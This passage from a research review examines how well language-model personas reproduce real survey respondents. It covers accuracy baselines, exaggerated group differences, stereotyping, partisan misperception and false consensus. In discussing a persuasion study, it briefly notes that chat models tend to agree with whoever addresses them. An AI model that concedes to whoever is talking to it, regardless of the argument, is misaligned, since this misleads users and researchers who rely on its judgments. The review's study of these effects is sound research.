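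Corrections also face opposition outside the laboratory, where politicians have an incentive to dispute any poll that makes their opponents look good. Druckman tested the effect of such opposition on 1,384 partisans by pairing corrections with either a warning that polls are unreliable or information that made the other party look worse. He concluded that corrections do not work reliably when they are paired with such messages.

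The instability of people's answers affects how to judge a simulation of partisans. In the election survey, the dehumanization that Democrats expected had a standard deviation of about 37 points. Suppose half of the variance comes from lasting differences between people and half from changes in each person's answers over time. Each part then has a standard deviation of about 26 points. A simulation in which each persona's answer never changed could match the 37 points in a single survey, but its personas would be far too consistent if surveyed again a month later. Under the same assumption, even digital twins that exactly matched each person's long-run average would have a correlation of only 0.71 with people's answers in any one month.

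## Simulated respondents compared with real survey answers

Researchers usually check persona simulation by repeating a survey that real people have already answered. They give a model one respondent's age, sex, education, party and similar details, ask it a survey question, and compare its answer with that person's. If they do this for every respondent, the simulated survey has the same mix of people as the real one, so any difference in the results comes from how the model answers.

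Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023), turned the details of real participants in a US election survey into short first-person descriptions. Given each description, GPT-3, an early language model, predicted how the person had voted or listed words to describe political groups. Its answers resembled the real ones closely enough within broad groups, such as each party's supporters, that the researchers proposed using models as stand-ins for human respondents. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, object that a simulation can match broad groups and still be wrong about narrower ones.

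### Individuals and totals

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares the accuracy of four models with that of a simple lookup table. For each profile, the table gives the most common answer among real people who share characteristics such as education, race, sex and political views. The researchers built the table from half of the respondents' answers and tested it on the other half.

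The researchers used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. They took another 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and the importance of God. They tested about 100 respondents per question. In one prompt they asked for the person's answer, and in another they asked for the probability of each possible answer. The table shows how often the single answers were exactly right.

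| Source of the prediction | US survey | World Values Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 62.2 percent on the US questions, higher than the lookup table. Part of the models' large deficit on the World Values Survey comes from near misses, because many of its questions have ten-point scales. Llama 3.3 70B missed by an average of 1.83 points, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table.

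The lookup table has a big advantage because it contains thousands of real answers to the same question. People often turn to simulation because nobody has asked the question yet. The result shows that a model is no substitute for existing data, but it doesn't show that a model is useless when there are none.

Judging a simulation by how accurately it predicts individuals' answers also rewards it for ignoring minority views. If 60 percent of a group hold one view and 40 percent hold the other, always giving the majority view is right 60 percent of the time. Answering at random in those proportions reproduces the group's split, but is right only (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why models give uniform answers, since developers train them to make accurate predictions. On a question about abortion law, GPT-4's answer would match a real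 person's 49 percent of the time. The answer of another person with the same sex, race, education and religion would match 44 percent of the time, and the most common answer for that profile would match 56 percent of the time.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports a more favorable result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. By the same arithmetic, if 70 percent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will match a random person 70 percent of the time, while two random people will agree only 58 percent of the time. A model can therefore outpredict another person by identifying the more popular life, which is useful, without resembling any individual.

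Chen and colleagues found that models were much better at reproducing totals, especially when they gave probabilities rather than single answers. On a measure of the difference between the real and simulated distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the models scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on the US questions with probabilities and between 0.056 and 0.090 with single answers. Gong and colleagues also got better distributions by asking about a group directly than by simulating its members.

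### How much a group label explains

A simulation can get the totals right and still give the wrong answers to the wrong people. To detect this, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a person's group predicts their answer. Their measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

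Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 6 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. The overall average is 5, and each group's average is 1 point away from it, so the variance between groups is 1² = 1. The variance within groups is 2.5² = 6.25. Group membership therefore explains 1/(1 + 6.25), or 14 percent, of the variation. The table shows how this changes if a simulation distorts the spread, the averages or both.

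| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | η² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answers | 6 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Members too alike | 6 and 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Members too alike, groups too far apart | 7 and 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Members too alike, groups too close together | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Shrinking the spread within each group raises η² from 0.14 to 0.50 even though the groups haven't moved apart. If the spread shrinks enough, η² can rise even when the groups move closer together. A simulation is over-determined when a group label predicts simulated answers more strongly than it predicts real ones.

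Chen and colleagues found some extreme cases of over-determination. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the models' answers. When the question was whether it is better for men to work outside the home while women look after it, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real answers and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers.

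Most of the differences were much smaller. The median excess was between about 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the survey, model and prompt, excluding one result based on mostly unusable answers. Small samples may account for part of the excess, because the human figures came from the full surveys and the simulated ones from only about 100 respondents per question. In a sample that small, group averages differ by chance, which raises η² even when the groups are the same. With seven political categories and 100 respondents, chance alone produces an average η² of (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 6 percent. That is far too little to explain the result for banks, but it could explain much of a typical excess.

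Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, avoid this problem by comparing people and models on the same large sample. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 people from 28 European countries and asked the models 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration and similar topics. Each profile contained 31 details, including the person's country, age and health, and how important they considered each of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The table divides the variation in answers into the part the profile predicts and the rest. All figures are percentages of the variation in people's real answers.

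| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted by the profile | 19.2 | 61.7 | 46.8 |
| Not predicted by the profile | 80.8 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | 100 | 87.2 | 61.5 |

The profile predicted less than 20 percent of the variation in people's answers but about 70 percent or more of the variation in each model's answers. Simulated respondents with the same profile differed from each other much less than real people with that profile do.

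More capable models don't seem to avoid over-determination. In most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of group labels more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports the same exaggeration in the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Flattening and exaggeration together

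Many researchers say that language models "flatten" groups, while others say that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Suchecki and Florès's results show how both can be true. The simulated answers varied less in total than people's answers did, which a researcher looking only at the total would report as flattening. But the part of the variation linked to the profile was two to three times as large as in people, so a researcher comparing groups would report exaggeration.

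"Flattening" can also mean that the groups themselves look too similar. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 Americans and asked 20 questions about climate change. The simulated answers had 28 percent less variance than the real ones. The models overstated concern about the climate in groups that had little of it and understated it in groups that were very concerned. Such a simulation could still be over-determined, as the table of invented groups shows, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure that.

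Some of the errors in their study went in the opposite direction. The models underestimated the concern of very conservative Black respondents by about 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also treated women as more concerned than men among White, Hispanic and Black respondents, although Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. So besides compressing group averages, the models applied a pattern from other groups to people it didn't fit.

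Whether simulated answers vary less or more than real ones depends heavily on the question. When Suchecki and Florès asked how interested people were in politics, 80 percent of Gemini's answers and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33 percent of real respondents' answers. A fifth of the real respondents had no interest at all, but only about one in a thousand simulated respondents did. On whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, the simulated answers varied more than the real ones, and the variation linked to the profile was over five times as large.

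Dias and colleagues' participants underestimated how much views vary within parties, which makes party membership look more informative than it is. The models err in the same direction, but the studies used different questions, so they can't show whether people or models exaggerate more.

### Choosing a group to target

Companies and campaigns often use surveys to find the group that feels most strongly about something. Chen and colleagues tested simulated respondents for this purpose. For each question and each way of dividing people, such as by education, they calculated the share of each group whose answers were at the high end of the scale. They then compared the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares in the real and simulated answers.

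Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gap between groups 2.3 times too large on the US questions and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey. The median exaggeration across the four models ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times. Sonnet also ranked the wrong group highest in 50 percent of the US comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones.

The models sometimes produced large divisions between groups whose real answers barely differ. One question was whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for. The real answers of people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Sonnet's differed by 74. Chen and colleagues counted a division as false if the real gap was at most 10 points and the simulated gap was at least 25. On the World Values Survey, that happened in 28 percent of comparisons for Sonnet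 and up to 41 percent for other models.

Choosing the wrong group matters little when the groups hardly differ. On the question about government responsibility, a campaign that targeted the wrong education level would reach a group whose support was at most 5 points lower. The campaign would lose more by believing that the groups were divided, because it might then pay for separate messages or give up on a policy that both groups would accept.

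The figures for wrong choices may also make the models look worse than they are. With about 100 respondents per question, each of the seven political categories averages about 14 people. A survey of 14 real people per category would often pick the wrong group too, though Chen and colleagues didn't report how often. Simulating more respondents would reduce the error from small samples, but not the models' bias.

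In some studies, people exaggerate gaps by a broadly similar amount. Online workers in a study by Dias and colleagues placed the parties about 1.5 to 1.8 times as far apart as they were. But Dias and colleagues compared average positions on three divisive issues, while Chen and colleagues compared shares of groups on many subjects.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

People often hold combinations of opinions that don't match any party's program. Someone may want lower taxes, legal marijuana and stricter gun laws. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how strongly one of a person's opinions predicts the others. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) measured constraint in 28 models by comparing the models' simulated answers to 52 questions with real answers from the 2024 General Social Survey.

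One of their measures is the share of variation in answers that a single scale can explain. If everyone's opinions followed from their position on a left-right scale, that share would be very high. Across the models, it was substantially higher for simulated respondents than for people. When the researchers removed the influence of the persona's traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people. The models therefore link opinions on different subjects largely through the same few demographic details, and they miss some of the weaker links between real people's opinions.

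Suchecki and Florès found the same thing with a measure of how many independent dimensions a set of answers contains. With 15 questions, it can range from 1, if all the answers move together, to 15, if they are unrelated. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question in a separate request without seeing their earlier answers, so the extra agreement between answers can't come from matching earlier ones. It must come from the profile and how the models interpret it.

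Language models can also infer too much from information other than demographic labels. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used models to simulate participants in three surveys about misinformation. The models overstated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. They also relied too heavily on participants' attitudes and behavior and largely ignored information about their social contacts, which did matter for real people.

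Still, a model can predict well which opinions go together. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans whether they agreed with 64 statements on many topics. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and had it predict that person's answer to another, repeating this for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations in GPT-4o's predictions matched the real ones well (*r* = 0.77). The match was almost as good (0.72) for pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o's accuracy didn't depend only on the two statements being about the same thing.

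But GPT-4o's correlations were much too strong. The real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each correlation used only five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. If GPT-4o predicts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the known answer rises from 1 to 5, the prediction hardly changes, but the correlation is 0.87 because the data contain no individual people who depart from the pattern. The results are good evidence that GPT-4o's predictions reflect which opinions are more closely related, but weak evidence of how much they exaggerate the relationships.

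Each question in the surveys of partisans was about a party's position on a single issue, so the surveys don't show whether people also overestimate how consistent others' opinions are across issues.

### Inference, memory or stereotype

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) examines how models arrive at these answers. The researchers used models to simulate more than 17,000 Americans who had answered 30 policy questions in 2021. The models from commercial providers matched the real answers about 71 percent of the time on average, with about 31 percent fewer errors than always guessing the majority view.

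Shor and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 show that totals can hide larger errors about groups. The model's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 10 points for the whole sample, but by 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans, so errors in opposite directions must have partly canceled out. They also conclude that models do worse on uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. But GPT-3.5 was off by 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than for Republicans as a whole, so it seems to have more trouble with Republicans in general than with rare combinations of traits.

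Stereotyping fits the evidence better than correct inference or memory of published results. A model that inferred people's views correctly would give each characteristic about as much weight as it has among real people, but Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party, with much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. A model that remembered published results should have been more accurate about Republicans, who are a large and often surveyed group.

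But a model could also make party look too important even if its estimates for both parties are accurate. Suppose it correctly estimates that 55 percent of one party and 45 percent of the other support a policy. If it gives the most likely answer for each person, every simulated member of the first party will support the policy and every member of the second will oppose it, turning a real gap of 10 points into a gap of 100. Chen and colleagues' prompt for single answers encourages this by telling the model to "predict how this specific person would answer" from the profile alone. Following that instruction perfectly will produce answers that depend more on the profile than real people's answers do.

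Two of their results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Over-determination also appeared when the models gave probabilities, which can show disagreement within a group. Political views also make so little difference to confidence in banks that the most common answer is probably the same in nearly every political category. A model that was accurate about this and always gave each group's most common answer would have shown little or no political division. The models that showed a large division seem to have been wrong about what liberals or conservatives think about banks.

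Comparing simulated answers with a survey can't show whether such an idea comes from the training text, the later chat training or the prompt. It can't easily identify projection either. Suchecki and Florès's simulated respondents were, on average, more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and more supportive of reducing income differences than the real ones. These differences could reflect the models' default views, but the researchers would have needed the models' answers without a persona to test this.

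"Stereotyping" may be too narrow a description of the models' errors. When Suchecki and Florès asked about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the importance of caring for nature accounted for 54 percent of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and 62 percent in GPT-5-mini's, but only 25 percent in people's. For people, the country they lived in mattered more. Respondents reported the importance of caring for nature themselves, yet the models still overweighted it. The models seem to give too much weight to any detail that sounds relevant to the question, and a party label is often the most relevant-sounding detail in a short profile.

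## Tests of whose view a persona expresses

A persona's answer might resemble what members of the group it portrays say, what outsiders imagine they say, or what the model says without a persona. When GPT-4o played a Republican in Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiment on green consumption, its average answer fell between Republicans' own answers and Democrats' guesses of those answers. It could be a blend of the two, or the model's default answer could happen to lie between them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need data that most surveys don't collect, such as outsiders' imitations of the group or the model's answers without a persona.

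### Members' words and outsiders' imitations

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the United States for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, which covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers also told four models to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity, and collected 100 answers per question from each source.

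One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on topics where the groups differ most, such as immigration. Others asked for judgments, such as whether a message is toxic.

To compare the texts, the researchers first removed words that name the identity. They then used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each model answer, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest imitation by an outsider, and tested which was closer on average. They used five other measures, based on shared words, average distances, and ratings of the answers on a five-point scale.

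With six measures and four models, there are 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

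On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders in just over half of cases when they answered as a woman (26 of 48) or as a member of Generation Z (27 of 48). They showed no such pattern on toxicity and similar judgments, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When models answered as non-binary people, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one mentioned using two sets of pronouns.

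Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People writing on the internet rarely state their race, gender or eyesight, and a text that mentions "the Asian person" may well be written by someone else. A label in the prompt may therefore lead the model to draw more on text about a group than on text by its members. This could explain why such different groups were affected. White Americans seldom mention being White, although other people mention it, and other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

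Names offer a partial test of this explanation, because text often appears with its author's name. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real Black men and women. Names helped less for White men and women. But a name indicates race less clearly than a label does, so it might reduce stereotyping simply by making race less prominent.

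Wang and colleagues acknowledge that members' answers and outsiders' imitations often didn't differ significantly. This weakens the comparison, because a model can be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members. The models also varied their answers between identities more than the human imitators did, which imitation of outsiders alone can't explain.

Uniform answers could also produce part of the result. Suppose three members answer 1, 3 and 5, three outsiders all answer 3, and the model always answers 3. All three averages are 3, but the model's average distance is 0 from the outsiders and 1.33 from the members. One of the six measures avoids this problem because it compares only average ratings. For the White persona, the model was closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons (four models on six measures), so at least three of the four models must have been closer to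 outsiders on that measure too. The counts for the other two identities don't guarantee this.

These models date from 2023. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five newer ones on 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions by non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the least varied and used the most distinctive vocabulary. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups. Lutz and colleagues treat this as stereotyping Hispanic people as foreigners. But they had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison, and some Hispanic Americans do mix languages online.

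### Partisan questionnaires for personas

Kang and colleagues approached the question from the members' side. Real partisans misjudge their opponents, so a persona that answers as a member would should misjudge them in the same way. Kang and colleagues gave personas three questionnaires that real partisans had answered and calculated a gap from each:

- The hostility gap is how much better a party's own members rate it, on traits such as morality and intelligence, than the other party's members do.
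- The subversion gap is how much more willing to undermine democracy a party seems to its opponents than to its own members.
- The meta-perception gap is how much more extreme people expect the other party's ratings to be than they really are.

They also used Cohen's *d* and the Wasserstein distance. Cohen's *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so it is too high if the simulated answers vary too little. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that answers would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. If a simulation puts a tenth of respondents at 5 when they belong at 3, and is otherwise correct, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points.

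The table shows selected hostility results for Democrats. Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B are base models. In the "labels" rows, the prompt lists demographic questions with the persona's answers, such as a question about party followed by "Republican". In the "backstory" rows, the prompt contains a long invented life story.

| Who answered | Hostility gap | Cohen's *d* | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
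| People | 1.630 | 2.208 | |
| Mistral-Small, labels | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-Small, backstory | 1.016 | 0.995 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, labels | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, backstory | 0.699 | 0.973 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o, backstory and expert analysis | 1.262 | 3.632 | 0.155 |

When personas were given labels, the hostility between the parties almost disappeared, leaving a gap of 0.048. Kang and colleagues call such personas shallow, meaning that they answer as an outsider thinks a member would. But an outsider imitating a Democrat would surely rate Democrats highly. It seems more likely that the label had little effect and both parties' personas gave much the same answers.

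The GPT-4o method failed in a different way. It had the model analyze each backstory in the role of experts, such as a psychologist or a political scientist, and then reason about what the person would answer. This produced a large gap, but the personas' answers varied much less than people's, while those from Mistral-Small with backstories varied more. Dividing each gap by its *d* gives a standard deviation of about 0.74 for people, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Mistral-Small.

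On subversion, the same GPT-4o method nearly matched the Democrats' gap, but its answers again varied too little. For Republicans, the gap was also too large (0.499 instead of 0.398), and *d* was 4.56 instead of 1.95.

Labels produced the most erratic results on meta-perceptions. The gap for people in the Republican column is 1.182.

| Model | Labels | Backstory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.770 | 1.006 |
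| Qwen2-72B | 4.449 | 2.720 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.500 | 1.059 |

A negative gap means the personas expected more favorable ratings from the other party than it gave. With the same labels, one model reversed the human error and two others made it almost four times as large. The GPT-4o method gave 0.408 here and −0.171 in the Democratic column.

### Why long backstories helped

A base model writes a backstory by answering open-ended interview questions from an oral history project, one after another. A second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or contain stray material such as computer code. The researchers then ask the persona about characteristics such as its age, education and party, and match it to a real participant with similar ones.

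Kang and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the improvement, using Mistral-Small and the meta-perception questionnaire. The simulation became more accurate when they increased the number of available backstories from about 2,500 to 41,000, and when they increased the number of interview questions from one to ten, which lengthened the average backstory from 598 to 2,107 words. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

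The model invents these backstories, so they contain no new information about real Democrats or Republicans. Imagining someone's life without new information didn't make people's guesses more accurate. Backstories may still help a base model because long first-person text resembles documents in which real people wrote about themselves, and so leads the model to use what it learned from those documents. The tests don't show whether this is the reason, because they include no equally long first-person text without the personal details.

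The advantage of backstories over labels also varied. On the subversion gap for Democrats, Qwen2-72B scored 0.336 with labels and 0.381 with backstories, compared with 0.445 for people. For Republicans, Mixtral 8x22B came closer to the human figure of 0.398 with an earlier method's short backstories (0.335) than with the long ones (0.214).

### Favoring one's own side

People also treat members of their own group differently from outsiders. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-Small backstories and had the resulting personas play two games that researchers had earlier run with partisans. In the dictator game, a player divides money with someone else. In the trust game, a player sends money that triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. The table shows how much more money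 players gave or sent to members of their own party than to opponents, averaged over the two parties.

| Game and year | People | Backstory only | With year and consistency filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

Backstories alone reproduced at most half of the favoritism in three of the four experiments. The results came much closer to the human results when the prompt also stated the year of the original experiment and the researchers reminded personas of their identity and filtered out implausible answers. Some errors don't show in the averages, however. In the 2014 game, the personas were more generous than people to both parties, by about 0.6 to 0.8. In the 2019 trust game, the simulation understated Democrats' favoritism (1.49 instead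 of 2.11) and overstated Republicans' (2.00 instead of 1.76).

Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to ask why the 2019 experiments had found more favoritism than the earlier ones. The researchers who ran the 2019 experiments suspected that Americans had become more partisan. In the simulated dictator game, changing the year from 2014 to 2019 raised favoritism by 0.40, but switching to the 2019 instructions raised it by 1.18. Those instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. The change in instructions is a plausible explanation, but the simulation can't establish it without a test on real players, because a language model may react to the last line of a prompt more strongly than a person does.

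In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation covering both persona projects, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures come from instructing assistants to role-play and don't reflect a limit of language models in general. Moon and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They measured how well models predict real Reddit conversations and found that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was typically 50 to 100 percent higher in chat models than in their base models. But predicting conversation is a different task from answering a survey. In the partisan questionnaires, GPT-4o and the base models were also tested with different methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of chat training. The base models also did badly when given only labels.

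Chat models can also show in-group favoritism, at least in a simple task. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave four models personas and had them rate how strongly another person felt an emotion, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. For each of 6,050 events, they changed only the identities of the persona and the other person. The models generally gave higher ratings when the two belonged to the same group.

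The difference was large in Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.73 standard deviations for race, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was only 0.66, 0.33 and −0.19. These are standard deviations of the average ratings for different pairs of identities, so they don't show how large the difference was in points on the rating scale. People also tend to empathize more with their own group, but Hou and colleagues had no human ratings on the same task. The models might have reacted partly to seeing the same identity twice in the prompt.

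### The model's default answer

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports how four models voted on 47 proposals when given no persona, only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." These votes are the nearest thing the models have to a view of their own. Llama3-8B voted for 46 of the proposals, Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B for 43 each, and Qwen-7B for 39. Qwen-7B voted most like the Greens, and the other three most like the Parliament's center-left and liberal groups. This could reflect a political leaning, but a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would produce much the same record.

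According to the review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), models given little context fall back on default answers, which for instruction-tuned models in the United States mostly match the views of liberal, secular people with college degrees. But this leaning doesn't always carry over to personas. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 portrayed groups as hardly more liberal than their real members. A model trained without the usual moral guardrails exaggerated groups' liberalism the most, so later safety training can't be the only source of a liberal lean.

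Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recorded the opinions of 391 people in the United Kingdom before and after they read Reddit comments on three topics. Six models then simulated each person from demographic and personality data. None of the models reproduced the starting opinions. When the researchers supplied the real starting opinions, five of the six models predicted the later opinions with no overall bias in either direction, although individual errors remained. Some of the error in a simulation may therefore come from a wrong starting opinion, before the persona reacts to anything.

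### False consensus in models

If models project, their estimates of what other people think should lean towards their own answers. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four then-current models on the four stories Ross and colleagues had given to students. They created 40 student characters, who differed in name, gender and nationality. In most cases, all 40 made the same choice, so there was no group that had chosen differently to compare them with. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree.

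The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for the first option was when the model or person had chosen that option instead of the other.

| First option | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a term paper alone | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Let a supermarket use a remark | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
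| Pay a traffic fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for space research | about 9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

Choi and colleagues list a human difference of 17.2 for the last story, but that is Ross and colleagues' average over all four stories. Calculated from that average and the differences for the other three stories, the figure for the last story is about 9. GPT-4 and Llama 2 therefore showed about twice the human effect on that story, rather than roughly matching it.

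The effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 tests, but it is weak evidence about projection. The researchers assigned the choice, so it wasn't the model's own view. A model may also have treated the assigned choice as evidence about other people, which Dawes argued is reasonable.

The effect was also sensitive to the prompt. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice in the supermarket story, Claude's difference went from 25.5 to −29.5 points and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0. Adding an irrelevant passage raised Llama 2's difference from 1.0 to 37.0 points. These estimates seem to depend more on the surrounding text than on a stable opinion.

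The traffic story provides a better test, because the models' free choices are known. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral chose to contest the ticket for all 40 characters. Contrary to what projection predicts, they estimated that 56 to 70 percent of people would pay the fine, even when the prompt said they had chosen to contest it.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models answered whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and gave the same answer to both about 90 percent of the time. This looks more like projection, but the statements were about common sense, so a model that agrees with most people and knows what they think would also give matching answers, without inferring their view from its own.

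Newer models don't all lean the same way. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, party and four other characteristics of 340 Americans and asked for each person's view on whether vaccines are safe.

| Source | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
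| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

The third model, Gemini 3 Flash, was nearly right on average but gave the neutral answer for only 1 percent of people. If these assistants would all call vaccines safe when asked directly, projection should have made all three overstate agreement. GPT-5.4-mini did, but Claude understated it. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which fits a stereotype of Republicans as opposed to vaccines better than it fits projection.

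### Answering as the person or predicting the person

A prompt can tell a model to play a person or to predict what that person would do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared the two approaches using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply twice, once in the role of the original poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

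When playing the poster, the models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Four of the eight models erred mostly by accepting arguments that hadn't persuaded the real poster, three erred mostly by rejecting arguments that had, and one made both errors about equally. As observers, all eight erred mostly by rejecting arguments that had persuaded the poster.

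The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| | In the poster's role | As an observer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a change of mind | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Predicted one that didn't happen | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Total errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Replies judged successful | 79.6% | 20.4% |

Half of the replies had actually succeeded, so the last row should be 50 percent. Changing the role reversed the direction of the error but left its total size almost the same. A researcher using this model could conclude that people are easily persuaded or very stubborn, depending on wording that might seem unimportant.

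People show the opposite pattern, called the third-person effect, and tend to think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that the models concede more often in the poster's role because the argument then addresses them directly, and chat models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The observers' caution may also be partly reasonable. Most replies on such a forum probably fail, and a model that predicts accordingly will look too resistant in a sample that the researchers balanced so that half the replies succeeded.

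The role matters less in other results. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that richer profiles made predictions of individual survey answers more accurate, whether the prompt asked for role-play or for the person's most likely response. Differences between prompts can also come from their format rather than the role. Huang and Lee compared a casual prompt that addresses the model as "you" with a formal survey record. The formal version improved some measures of individual agreement, but a follow-up test linked the gain mainly to presenting the profile as a list.

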